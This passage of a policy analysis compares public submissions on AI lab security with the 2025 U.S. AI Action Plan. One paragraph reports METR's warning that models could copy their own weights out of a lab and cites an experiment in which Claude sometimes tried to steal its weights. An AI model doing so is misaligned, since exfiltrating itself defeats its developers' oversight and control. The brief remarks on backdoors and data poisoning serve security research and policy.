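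Designation would give labs a clear place to go for help, but would not by itself require them to protect their weights. It would also overlap with the information technology sector, which already covers much of the industry. The idea was still a proposal more than a year later, when the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommended a 17th critical infrastructure sector limited to AI data centers.

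IAPS also proposed a pilot program to share cybersecurity information with AI developers, modeled on one of two existing programs. In the Energy Department's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), electric utilities install devices that send data about their network traffic to analysts, who compare it with government intelligence. In CyberSentry, CISA monitors the networks of critical infrastructure companies that volunteer.

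Either model would go further than Anthropic's proposed channel, through which labs and agencies would share what they had noticed, because monitoring can reveal an intrusion that the company has missed. But it would also give government analysts a view of networks that carry customers' conversations with AI models. A pilot would therefore need strict limits on what the devices collected, and IAPS did not propose any.

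Like Anthropic and OpenAI, IAPS wanted labs to receive classified threat information. It suggested briefings for AI developers and providers of advanced computing, similar to those in ODNI's Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative. METR asked the government to share counterintelligence "where appropriate" and to test the defenses of companies that requested it, using the methods of a state attacker.

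Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the NSA, the FBI and CISA to give AI labs tools and expertise as well as information. It called the labs' defenses "woefully inadequate", citing a 2024 letter from two OpenAI whistleblowers. The letter is weak evidence about the whole industry, but the estimates that put most labs at SL2 to SL3 also imply that they could not stop an attack by a leading state. The group expected labs to welcome the help and suggested using government contracts as an incentive if they did not.

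IAPS wanted better records of security flaws in AI systems. CISA funds the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, and NIST adds technical details in the National Vulnerability Database. IAPS asked CISA to adapt CVE for AI or create a separate process, and asked NIST to update its database. This would help labs with flaws in the software that runs their models, which engineers can usually fix with an update. A model's tendency to obey cleverly worded malicious instructions is harder to record because it may have no single cause or complete fix.

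The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) recommended recognizing frontier AI as essential infrastructure to gather data on cyber incidents. In 2022 Congress ordered CISA to write rules requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents, so recognition might have brought labs under those rules. The advocacy group saw sector status partly as a way for the government to learn from the labs, whereas IAPS presented it mainly as a way for the labs to get help.

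### When security should become compulsory

METR made lab security the first of its four priorities and came closer than IFP, IAPS or the developers to proposing a general security requirement. It wanted the government and companies to start by cooperating voluntarily on common practices, which would be stricter for models with more dangerous abilities and could be based on RAND's security levels. METR also wanted officials to prepare requirements they could impose if needed. These could make developers protect models above a certain capability level against at least cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to RAND's SL3. The government could demand more if a model appeared to threaten national security.

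Part of METR's reasoning was that the model itself might become an insider threat. METR reported that the length of tasks AI systems could complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert, had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes. It thought future systems might work independently for much longer, pursue goals their developers did not intend and copy their own weights out of the lab. It cited an experiment in which researchers from Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, found that Claude was sometimes willing to try to steal its own weights when given the opportunity.

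Isolated storage and limits on outgoing data could obstruct both a spy and a model trying to escape. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly noted that several SL5 measures would also help defend against AI agents and malicious insiders. This overlap strengthens the case for spending on security.

METR's thresholds would spare developers of less capable models the cost of strong security. But developers can measure a model's abilities only after some training, and a thief may copy the weights before testing is complete. METR partly addressed this by allowing the government to act on forecasts as well as test results. It also wrote that none of its proposals needed an entirely new regulatory framework, but it did not identify a law that would let the government impose security requirements on private labs.

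The Center for AI Policy made third-party national security audits of advanced AI its top priority. It wanted the audits to help security agencies understand the threats and to "verify the security of America's leading technologies". An outside auditor could check whether a lab's claims about its defenses were true, which a voluntary standard alone does not ensure. Auditors would also learn the lab's weak points in detail, so they would need strong security too.

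### Open models and a different idea of security

Many respondents wanted the government to encourage open AI, as Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reported after the White House released the comments. The Open Source Initiative and the Apereo Foundation, for example, asked for more development and use of open-source AI.

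In its *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, argued that openness can improve security. It said that decades of experience with open-source software suggest outsiders can help make a system secure if they can inspect it. Access to a model's training data and procedures would support more thorough safety certification. An organization could also run an open model on computers with no internet connection, so that its confidential information would never reach an AI company.

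This argument is mainly about the security of AI users. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers does not have to trust a developer with its patients' records. Lab security protects the developer's secrets from theft, and a company that has published its weights has fewer secrets to protect. An agency could therefore use open models for sensitive work and still support strong security at labs that keep their models closed.

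IFP warned, however, that an open model could contain a backdoor, a hidden instruction that changes the model's behavior in certain situations, and that nobody had a reliable way to detect one. Hugging Face's proposal partly addresses this concern, because publishing the training data and methods gives inspectors more to examine than the weights alone.

Hugging Face also argued that open models were matching or surpassing commercial ones on many tasks, and catching up faster than before. If that were true of the most important abilities, a stolen closed model would lose its value quickly, and there would be less reason to spend heavily on guarding it. The company's examples are inconclusive. One was a small model of its own that outperformed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on complex coding, but a specialized model can do well at one kind of task without matching a frontier model's broader abilities.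 A thief might also gain a great deal from having a new model a few months before open models catch up.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the government in its *CDT Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025) to promote "an open AI ecosystem" and to invest in the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. It wanted NIST to continue writing voluntary standards, with civil society groups taking part alongside companies and academics. It argued that NIST's work should address present harms such as discrimination and invasions of privacy, as well as the risk that AI could help people build weapons.

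The group's security concerns were about the government's own use of AI, which could leak sensitive information and give attackers more ways into federal systems. It wanted agencies to follow existing privacy and cybersecurity rules and to guard against new risks. Its insistence on public participation would be hard to reconcile with some proposals for lab security. NIST could write a general standard for data centers in public, but intelligence agencies would want to keep secret some of the threats that an SL5 standard addresses.

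IFP supported both stronger lab security and open models, depending on what a model could do. It wanted models with abilities that favor attackers over defenders, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, to stay secure, and it wanted the United States to support a thriving open-source ecosystem for other models. It noted that people had downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times in the previous month and DeepSeek's about 15 million times. To help American open models compete, it proposed federal prizes and free or subsidized hosting. A prizewinning general-purpose model would have to be reliable, have low potential for misuse and come with proof that it contained no backdoors. The backdoor condition would have been very hard to meet in 2025, given IFP's own view of backdoor detection.

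Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so someone has to measure the model's abilities first. IFP wanted to give this work to a reformed AI Safety Institute focused on national security. Its specialists would study American and foreign models, including the weights of unreleased ones, and report to national security officials. This would make the institute itself a target, and any weights it held would need protection as strong as the lab's. Chilukuri and colleagues also wanted the government to keep assessing the risks of open models and to be able to protect highly sensitive abilities if they emerged.

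METR gave another reason why openness and lab security are compatible. A developer that can protect its weights can later choose to publish them, share them with trusted partners or keep them private, but it loses control of that choice once a thief has copied them. Even a company that intends to release a model therefore has some reason to guard it until testing is complete.

### How common the subject was

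The government received more than the 10,068 responses it posted, because NITRD first removed duplicate and non-responsive submissions. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) on April 29, comes closest to a count of what the responses contained. IFP used AI to extract recommendations from the submissions and put them in a searchable database. Individuals sent about 93% of the responses. Around 95% of these individual responses related to copyright, and over 90% were extremely short and contained no substantive proposal.

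IFP identified 721 submissions from organizations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas, and counted 4,784 recommendations. It sorted these into 20 topics, and a recommendation could belong to more than one. The table shows the eight topics IFP described in detail, which it chose because they overlapped with its own interests.

| Topic | Recommendations | Share of the 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
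| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open-source AI | 156 | 3% |

The 15% for security is best read as a rough upper limit for lab security, which IFP did not count separately. The category includes standards for frontier labs and research on protecting model weights, but also mandatory tests of advanced models and the use of AI to fix flaws in power grids and other infrastructure. IFP also counted recommendations rather than organizations, so a think tank with ten proposals has ten times the effect on the figures of a company with one.

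These numbers may be unreliable. IFP gave 721 as both the number of submissions from organizations and the number of recommendations on security, which may be a coincidence or a mistake. It also reported 9,313 responses from individuals, which leaves 755 others, but did not explain why it analyzed only 721. Its announcement includes no estimate of how often the AI misread or misclassified a recommendation.

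IFP found that think tanks were more likely than other organizations to focus on security and export controls, while frontier developers concentrated on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation. Consistent with this, IFP and IAPS made detailed proposals, while most of the developers made scattered requests. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, also responded, Just Security reported.

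The privacy professionals' association IAPP reviewed 755 comments from organizations. Its *AI in every home* lists education and job training, data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and industry as the major themes. Respondents also frequently raised copyright, privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. Lab security is not on the list, which suggests it was a specialist concern even among organizations.

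*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), classified responses by outlook rather than topic. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to discard 485 responses that were off-topic, vague or not serious, and to give most of the remaining 9,583 two labels from a list of six, such as "Safety Advocate" or "National Security Hawk". In an initial check, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the outlook about 85% of the time, though both could have made the same mistakes. The researchers found little advocacy for safety among technology companies, with Anthropic a notable exception. The labels don't show how many respondents wanted better lab security, because those respondents could fit several of the categories.

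Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, compared the submissions with the finished plan using topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often appear together. They concluded that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development, and gave less space to those of individuals. Their "security" covers more than lab security, and a shared topic does not show that officials took an idea from any particular submission.

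## What the July 2025 plan says about security

Anthropic and others had asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it seven weeks before the White House published the AI Action Plan. The plan gives the institute a role in most of its security provisions.

### From AISI to CAISI

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that, as late as May 29, officials planned to keep the word "safety" in the AI Safety Institute's new name, and that an early draft of the press release left its responsibilities largely unchanged. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had long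 used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He also promised that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards", but did not say what those standards were.

The department gave CAISI six tasks:

- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.
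- Compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign AI.
- Look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems.
- Develop and conduct evaluations with other agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the Intelligence Community (IC).
- Represent the United States abroad, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

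Much of this continued AISI's work. CAISI stayed inside NIST, remained the industry's main government contact and still needed developers' consent to test their models. The attention to foreign systems and foreign regulation fit the new administration's priorities.

None of the six tasks specifically addresses how well a lab guards its own secrets. Guidelines on "the security of AI systems" could cover protecting model weights, but the department did not mention weights, staff or data centers. President Biden had been more specific in January 2025, when he told AISI to write security guidelines for training and operating frontier models.

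The center has since changed its name again. In September 2026, President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence" (Leong 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists almost the same tasks.

### Recommendations without legal force

The plan's three authors were Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the AI and crypto czar; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. In *Trump's Plan for AI*, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) stressed that the plan's key proposals were only proposals and relied on tools the federal government already had.

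The White House listed the plan's specific measures under the label "Recommended Policy Actions". In the introduction, which CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces with comments by CNAS experts, the White House wrote that the plan's objective is to "articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". The law firm McDermott Will & Emery called these "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, classifies the plan as applying primarily to the government rather than to the private sector (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). A company would break no law by ignoring the plan. The plan also provides no money, since only Congress can appropriate it, and sets no deadlines for its security actions.

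The plan still carries some weight because agencies answer to the president. OSTP is responsible for overseeing its implementation, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's hearing charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). President Trump also signed three executive orders on the day the plan was published, which turned some of its recommendations into instructions. They covered data center permits, exports of American AI, and the political neutrality of models the government buys. The export packages were to include security measures for AI, but none of the orders was about protecting American labs.

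The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, counted 103 recommended actions in the plan and argued in *The AI Action Plan* that those meant to protect AI innovation would be unenforceable unless Congress acted. That is true of anything a lab might refuse to do, but it matters less for help that a lab wants, since an agency can share a warning or test a willing company's defenses without a new law.

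The plan does recommend obligations on other subjects. It would "require" institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also recommends that agencies contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It sets no similar contracting condition on how well developers protect those models from theft.

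### Three jobs under one word

The White House used "security" to mean three things. The first is protecting AI developers' models, research and staff from spies, thieves and saboteurs. The second is preventing attackers from tampering with the AI that users such as government agencies and power companies rely on. The third is testing whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

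The jobs overlap, but doing one well may not accomplish the others. An agency could run a model that resists every malicious input while a foreign intelligence service copies the model's weights from the developer. CAISI could establish that a model is dangerous without making it harder to steal.

Six of the plan's 30 headings deal mainly with these jobs and contain 15 recommended actions, only one of which is expressly about protecting AI developers. The table covers the main security provisions, including two from elsewhere in the plan.

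| Provision | Who leads | Main verb | Who or what it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for AI developers | Defense, Homeland Security (DHS), CAISI and other intelligence agencies | Collaborate | Leading American developers |
| Standards for high-security data centers | Defense, the IC, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI | Create | Military and intelligence AI |
| Limits on adversaries' technology | Nobody named | Maintain, ensure | AI infrastructure in the United States |
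| AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) | DHS | Establish | Critical infrastructure sectors |
| Guidance on AI vulnerabilities | DHS | Issue and maintain | Private organizations |
| Standard on AI assurance | Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Publish | Intelligence agencies |
| AI in incident response | NIST, including CAISI | Partner | Organizations that depend on AI |
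| Intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Five bodies, with no leader named | Prioritize, collect, distribute | National security in general |
| Tests of frontier models | CAISI | Evaluate | The country, against misuse of AI |
| Tests of adversaries' models | CAISI | Evaluate and assess | Americans who use foreign AI |

### The one action for AI developers

The provision closest to lab security appears under "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", where the White House called it essential to address risks to American AI companies and their "talent, intellectual property, and systems". It recommended only that the Defense Department, DHS, CAISI and other relevant parts of the intelligence community "collaborate" with "leading American AI developers". The purpose is to "enable" companies to guard their own "AI innovations" against dangers such as malicious hackers and insiders.

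This is an unusually large group to lead one task, and no single agency is responsible for the result. The Defense Department includes the National Security Agency, which knows a great deal about foreign hackers. The FBI investigates foreign spying inside the United States, so it would be an obvious partner on insider threats. The White House did not name it, although the plan's wording allows it to take part as a member of the intelligence community.

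The words "collaborate" and "enable" leave protection to the companies. Agencies could fulfill the recommendation by giving labs classified warnings, testing their defenses and helping them screen employees, or by only holding a few meetings. The White House did not specify what agencies should produce, how well labs should be protected or how to judge whether they had become more secure. This vagueness also lets a willing agency offer most of the help that labs and think tanks requested in March.

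The wording is also broad about what needs protection. "AI innovations" can include algorithms and training data as well as weights. "Talent" probably refers to researchers whom a foreign intelligence service or competitor might recruit, though the White House did not explain the term. The phrase "leading American AI developers" is narrower but undefined, and it does not clearly cover the companies that own the data centers where developers keep their weights.

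Janet Egan, who commented on this provision for CNAS, wanted the support to reach data center owners and operators too. Egan argued that companies lack the threat intelligence to deal with sophisticated adversaries on their own, and expected the provision to play "a key role" in closing that gap. Egan also thought that mandatory requirements might eventually be necessary, but the provision does nothing to prepare for them.

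The White House introduced the provision by citing the need to "appropriately balance the dissemination of cutting-edge AI technologies with national security concerns". The rest of the plan strongly favors dissemination, through exports and open models, so an agency could reasonably conclude that it should help labs resist theft but not press them to publish less.

President Biden had already called for federal help of this kind in October 2024, when he told agencies in a memorandum to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. The memorandum was still in effect when the plan appeared. President Trump replaced it in June 2026 and offered "willing" companies partnerships to secure their AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

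### Data centers for military and intelligence use

The plan's most demanding security language is about data centers. The White House expected agencies to use AI with some of the government's most sensitive data, and wrote that the data centers involved "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is close to RAND's description of the attackers that SL5, its highest security level, is meant to withstand. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

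To reach this goal, the White House recommended new technical standards for "high-security AI data centers". The Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and NIST would lead the work with industry and federally funded research centers. Unlike the recommendation to collaborate with developers, this one would produce something readers can check, since they can see whether the standards exist and which attackers they address.

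The heading, however, is "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". The introductory text refers to data centers where agencies' models "are deployed" and does not mention the clusters where companies train them. The House committee's charter likewise describes the purpose as protecting "sensitive government AI workloads". A second action under the heading also serves the government, by promoting agencies' use of classified computing environments.

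CSET listed "enhanced lab and datacenter security" among the respondents' ideas that the plan included. This is fair as a broad summary, but it could suggest that the two provisions cover the same places. As with Anthropic's procurement proposal, protecting the government's copy of a model could leave the lab's other copies exposed.

The standards could still help commercial labs. The recommended action does not forbid wider use, and much of the engineering would be the same for a private cluster. A company could adopt the standards voluntarily, or a customer could require them by contract.

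### Adversaries' technology and exports

The White House also wanted to keep adversaries' equipment out of American AI infrastructure. Under a heading mainly about faster permits, it recommended "security guardrails" and an AI computing stack (the chips and software that models run on) "built on American products". It also recommended that energy and telecommunications systems supporting AI development be free of adversaries' information technology, including software and relevant hardware.

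This would benefit private labs directly, because a compromised part can give a spy a way in or let a saboteur shut down a site. It would not address other routes, such as bribing an employee.

No agency has the lead on this provision, but Geoff Gertz of CNAS noted that a 2019 executive order already lets the Commerce Department block or restrict the import and use of such technology from foreign adversaries. He took the passage as a sign that a long-awaited rule for data centers might be coming. The provision is therefore one of the few on security with an obvious path to binding duties for companies, which would cover what they buy.

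Under the same heading, the White House recommended opening federal land to data centers. It did not repeat President Biden's condition that companies leasing such land submit a lab-security plan.

The plan does set a security condition for exports. The Commerce Department would gather proposals from groups of companies for packages of American chips, models and software, and agencies would then help arrange deals that met "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The White House did not describe these requirements, which could cover the protection of model weights stored abroad or only matters such as who may use the chips.

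Under other export provisions, the government would enforce chip controls more strictly, including through features that reveal a chip's location, and try to persuade allies to adopt similar restrictions. The Commerce and State Departments would also develop and share "technology protection measures" with other countries, including for basic research and universities. These measures could reduce leaks from academic work, but the text does not mention research inside AI companies.

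### Protecting the organizations that use AI

The plan proposes an AI-ISAC through which critical infrastructure sectors, not just AI labs, could share information and intelligence about threats to AI security. DHS would set it up with CAISI and the national cyber director's office.

According to the accompanying text, operators of critical infrastructure, many of them short of money, face more capable attackers and could use AI to defend themselves. Their AI systems would then need protection too, because attackers might poison the data a model learns from or feed it adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make it fail. A water utility that discovered such an attack could warn hospitals and banks through the center.

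Labs could contribute a good deal to this exchange because they see how people misuse their models, and they might receive useful warnings in return. The existing information technology sector already covers much of the AI industry. But the White House did not mention AI developers as members or promise them intelligence about spies targeting them. The benefit to labs would depend on whom DHS admitted and what it allowed members to share.

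Two further actions under the same heading concern flaws in AI systems. DHS would issue guidance to private organizations on fixing AI-specific vulnerabilities and responding to threats. Agencies would also share known vulnerabilities "as appropriate" through existing channels. The words "as appropriate" matter because intelligence agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret to exploit it. Labs would benefit mainly by learning about weaknesses in the software that runs their models.

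"Promote Secure-By-Design AI Technologies and Applications" covers the government's own AI. In cybersecurity, "secure by design" usually means that a manufacturer builds protection into its product instead of leaving security to customers. The section's stated aim is to protect the systems the government relies on from "spurious or malicious inputs", especially in national security work. The dangers include poisoned data and privacy attacks, in which someone tries to extract private information from a model.

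The Defense Department would continue to refine its guides to responsible and generative AI. ODNI would publish a standard for intelligence agencies on AI assurance, which means checking that a system behaves as intended and can withstand attack. The standard could affect labs indirectly if agencies began to demand evidence of assurance from their suppliers.

The section on incident response addresses the possibility that AI systems could fail and disrupt critical services. NIST would work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to add AI to response teams' standards and equipment, including the "fly-away kits" that specialists take to the site of an attack. CISA would revise federal agencies' playbooks to require agency security chiefs to consult AI officials and CAISI. The Defense Department, DHS and ODNI would encourage responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

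A response team that understands AI could also help a lab work out what an intruder had copied or changed. The White House did not mention this use, and the consultation requirement applies to federal officials. Writing for CNAS, Morgan Peirce called the actions "welcome but insufficient" because partnerships between government and industry had focused on sharing information. Peirce wanted officials and companies to write joint playbooks and practice together before an incident. This criticism applies strongly to theft, because a lab that first meets its federal contacts after a breach may lose the hours when it could still limit the damage.

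### Testing models and watching foreign projects

The White House put CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks, "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Other agencies would contribute expertise on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI would also work with national security agencies and research institutions to maintain a set of tests, and the government would try to recruit leading AI researchers. Caleb Withers of CNAS observed that CAISI's survival had at first been uncertain, and hoped the plan's support would help it attract staff and work with industry.

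The White House justified the tests partly by arguing that American models were the most capable, so their dangers were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would have later. How much warning the tests give depends on lab security. If a foreign government must develop a dangerous ability itself, the United States may have months or years to prepare. If it steals the weights instead, it has the ability as soon as it can run the model.

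CAISI would also examine adversaries' models, looking for backdoors and malign foreign influence in AI that Americans might use, and comparing the abilities of American and foreign systems. A separate provision has CAISI study whether Chinese frontier models follow the Communist Party's talking points. These tests would help protect people who adopt foreign models, and could help officials judge how far foreign developers trail American ones.

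A DARPA-led research program would try to improve the interpretability, control and robustness of AI. The House committee explained these as understanding how systems work, keeping them under human control and withstanding attacks. Better control could help a lab restrain an AI agent with access to the lab's code and weights. The White House, however, justified the program by saying that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

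One of the provisions most relevant to espionage, under "Enable AI Adoption", recommends that the government "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects". The intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and OSTP would work together to do this. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a wider need for such cooperation, because intelligence agencies usually study foreign technology while the Commerce Department studies American technology, and the government rarely combines their work.

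Intelligence about a foreign project could reveal that its developers had stolen an American technique or were trying to. But the White House did not say who should receive the intelligence, and all the organizations it named are part of the government. Labs could receive it only under the separate recommendation to collaborate with developers.

### Words missing from the plan

The plan's text, excluding footnotes, does not contain the words "theft", "espionage" or "sabotage". The closest equivalent is a warning in the introduction that the United States must prevent its advanced technologies from "being misused or stolen by malicious actors". The White House did not identify those actors or technologies. The phrase "insider threats" appears once, in the action on helping developers.

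The plan mentions model weights only in the passage that encourages open models. There the White House explained that academics often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments, and left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". It did not discuss protecting the weights of models that developers keep closed.

The search also found no mention of security levels (RAND's or any others), distillation or confidential computing. The word "clearance" does not appear either, for individuals or companies.

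The plan could cover some of the proposals without using their terms. Weights are a form of intellectual property, which the White House wanted to protect, and officials could write a demanding data center standard without calling it SL5. It is harder to read the plan as covering clearances, which it doesn't mention. Agencies can collaborate with developers in many ways, but they can't ordinarily give classified warnings to lab employees who lack clearances.

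## Which proposals the plan adopted, narrowed or left out

The plan can adopt a proposal in different words, so a list of missing terms does not show which requests succeeded. The plan also has more than 90 recommendations, and almost any request for better security resembles one of them, so a fair comparison needs a fixed rule for what counts as adoption.

A proposal counts as adopted if the White House recommended the same action for the same beneficiary. It counts as narrowed if the White House recommended a similar action that is weaker or benefits someone else. It counts as left out if no recommended action matches it, even if an agency could do the same thing under a broader provision. The verdicts apply to the plan's text of July 23, 2025, not to what agencies did afterwards.

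| Proposal | Who asked | Closest provision in the plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national security testing body at NIST | Anthropic, IAPS, IFP, OpenAI | CAISI tests American and foreign frontier models | Adopted |
| More intelligence on foreign AI | Anthropic, IAPS | Agencies prioritize, collect and distribute it | Adopted |
| Channels between labs and intelligence agencies | Anthropic, IAPS, OpenAI, METR | Agencies collaborate with leading developers | Narrowed |
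| A threat-sharing program for AI developers | IAPS, Google | AI-ISAC for critical infrastructure sectors | Narrowed |
| Faster security clearances | Anthropic, OpenAI | None | Left out |
| Security standards for AI clusters and model weights | Anthropic, IAPS | Standards for military and intelligence data centers | Narrowed |
| Standards or research for confidential computing | Anthropic, IAPS, IFP, Google | None | Left out |
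| A pilot data center at SL4 | IFP | The same data center standards, and wider use of classified computing | Narrowed |
| Security commitments in exchange for permits or land | IFP, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Faster permits and federal land, without the exchange | Left out |
| Procurement incentives for better security | Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation | None | Left out |
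| Critical infrastructure status for AI | IAPS, Center for AI Policy | None | Left out |
| Better tracking of AI vulnerabilities | IAPS | Agencies share known flaws through existing channels | Narrowed |
| Export limits on certain model weights | Anthropic | None; the new controls cover chipmaking equipment | Left out |
| A study of security for highly agentic models | Anthropic | None; a research program covers control of AI | Left out |

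The White House adopted two of the 14 proposals, narrowed five and left out seven.

### The close calls

The proposals for a government testing body were the clearest success, but the Commerce Department had settled the matter seven weeks before the plan, when it turned AISI into CAISI. The plan kept CAISI and gave it more work. IFP had wanted the institute to report directly to national security officials. IAPS would have accepted a new or relocated body, as long as the government had one "center of gravity" for testing and standards. CAISI stayed in the Commerce Department, and under the plan it works with the national security agencies but does not report to them.

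The provision on foreign AI matches the main request closely enough to count that request as adopted, although "prioritize" is a little weaker than the "top intelligence priority" Anthropic wanted. IAPS had asked more specifically for ODNI to study adversaries' talent, computing resources and leaders' intentions, and to send classified findings to the White House and two congressional committees. Anthropic had also asked that AI companies and the Five Eyes countries help monitor adversaries' progress. The plan gives neither a role in this work, so that request, judged separately, would count as narrowed.

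Two provisions each contain part of the channel that Anthropic described. The AI-ISAC would be a standing center for exchanging warnings, as Anthropic suggested, but the White House intended it for critical infrastructure sectors. The provision on collaboration with developers covers the AI labs but creates no channel. The plan allows, but does not recommend, that DHS admit AI labs to the center and that intelligence agencies use it to send them warnings, which together would give Anthropic most of what it asked for.

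IFP's pilot data center is the hardest proposal to classify. The plan's heading is "Build High-Security Data Centers", but the two actions under it are to write standards and to promote classified computing, and neither is an instruction to build anything. The plan does share IFP's security goal and even raises it, since the White House had in mind more dangerous attackers than those that define SL4. "Narrowed" seems right because the plan leaves out construction.

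The plan recommends faster permits but does not ask for the security commitments that IFP wanted from companies in exchange. It does recommend "security guardrails" under the same heading, but these concern equipment from foreign adversaries, so a company could comply with them and still leave its model weights poorly protected.

IAPS wanted CISA and NIST to change how they record vulnerabilities so that the records would suit AI. The White House recommended using existing channels to share vulnerabilities that agencies already know about. That helps with ordinary software bugs, but IAPS considered the existing records inadequate.

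Confidential computing and the study of agentic models count as left out only because the rule is strict. Officials writing a data center standard would very likely consider confidential computing. The plan's research program on AI control would also help with agents, as would a proposed "hackathon" in which academics test AI systems for security flaws and "use control". But Anthropic wanted to know what security requirements a lab should meet once it runs such agents, and research on making models more controllable does not establish those requirements.

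The only export control on model weights had been part of President Biden's Diffusion Rule. Janet Egan of CNAS noted that President Trump had rescinded the rule before the plan appeared and turned toward promoting American AI abroad. The plan proposes new export controls on components of chipmaking machines but none on models, though it does not permanently rule them out. Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, pointed to a 2024 Commerce Department report that found too little evidence to say restrictions on open models would never be appropriate. He thought the plan arguably left that position unchanged.

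### How a standard for labs became a standard for the government

The plan kept the ambition of the proposed security standards but not their original beneficiary, the AI labs. Anthropic wanted NIST standards for the clusters where labs train and run their models. IAPS wanted NIST standards at SL4 and SL5 for labs' model weights and other secrets, along with research to make those levels achievable.

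The corresponding action in AGORA's copy of the plan is to "create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". The White House kept the central idea, NIST's involvement and a highly capable adversary close to the one that defines SL5. IAPS's request is therefore the closer match on the choice of adversary.

The provision leaves out the training clusters, which hold a lab's newest work. IAPS had warned that a hostile state with access to unreleased models could gain advanced capabilities at a fraction of the cost. The provision's standard applies only after a model reaches a government data center, which is too late to prevent that access.

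The White House also changed what the standards should protect. It justified them by the sensitivity of the government's data, while Anthropic and IAPS were concerned about the model. A well-guarded site protects both to some extent, but the priorities differ. Protecting intelligence reports requires separating users with different clearances, while protecting weights requires keeping a very large file from leaving the site, for example by limiting how fast data can flow out.

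NIST is no longer the sole author of the standards, and the plan lists the Defense Department, the intelligence community and the National Security Council ahead of it. This could improve the standards, since those agencies know far more than NIST about state hackers, but it could also make them harder for labs to use. NIST normally publishes its standards, whereas defense and intelligence agencies can classify theirs, and the plan does nothing to get lab employees the clearances they would need to read classified ones. The provision leaves out the research that IAPS wanted, although industry and federally funded research centers are to help with the standards.

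Dean Ball drafted most of the plan as a senior policy adviser at OSTP, the White House science and technology office. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from after he left the government, he said the provision concerned data centers that work under contract for the intelligence community or the Defense Department, and was not "security regulation about private data centers".

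Such sites already have security standards, and Ball thought the hard question was whether to revise or discard them. He had heard people argue that private data centers might be more secure than classified ones, because the government does not update its rules and compliance becomes "a box-checking exercise". Anthropic and IAPS had asked the government to help labs meet a higher standard, but Ball was at least as concerned that the government's own standards were out of date.

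### Testing the pattern

It is partly true that, as the table suggests, the White House accepted proposals for coordination and for the government's own capacity but avoided duties, conditions and incentives for companies.

The White House left out all three proposals that would have put direct pressure on companies: the exchange of permits for security, the procurement incentives and the export limits on weights. Of the other 11, which mainly involved work by the government, it adopted two, narrowed five and left out four.

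Those four omissions do not fit the pattern, because a wish to spare companies from regulation cannot explain why the White House left out help that companies had requested. Faster clearances, a standard for confidential computing and a study of agentic models would not have required labs to do anything. Critical infrastructure status is more debatable, because it might have brought reporting duties as well as help.

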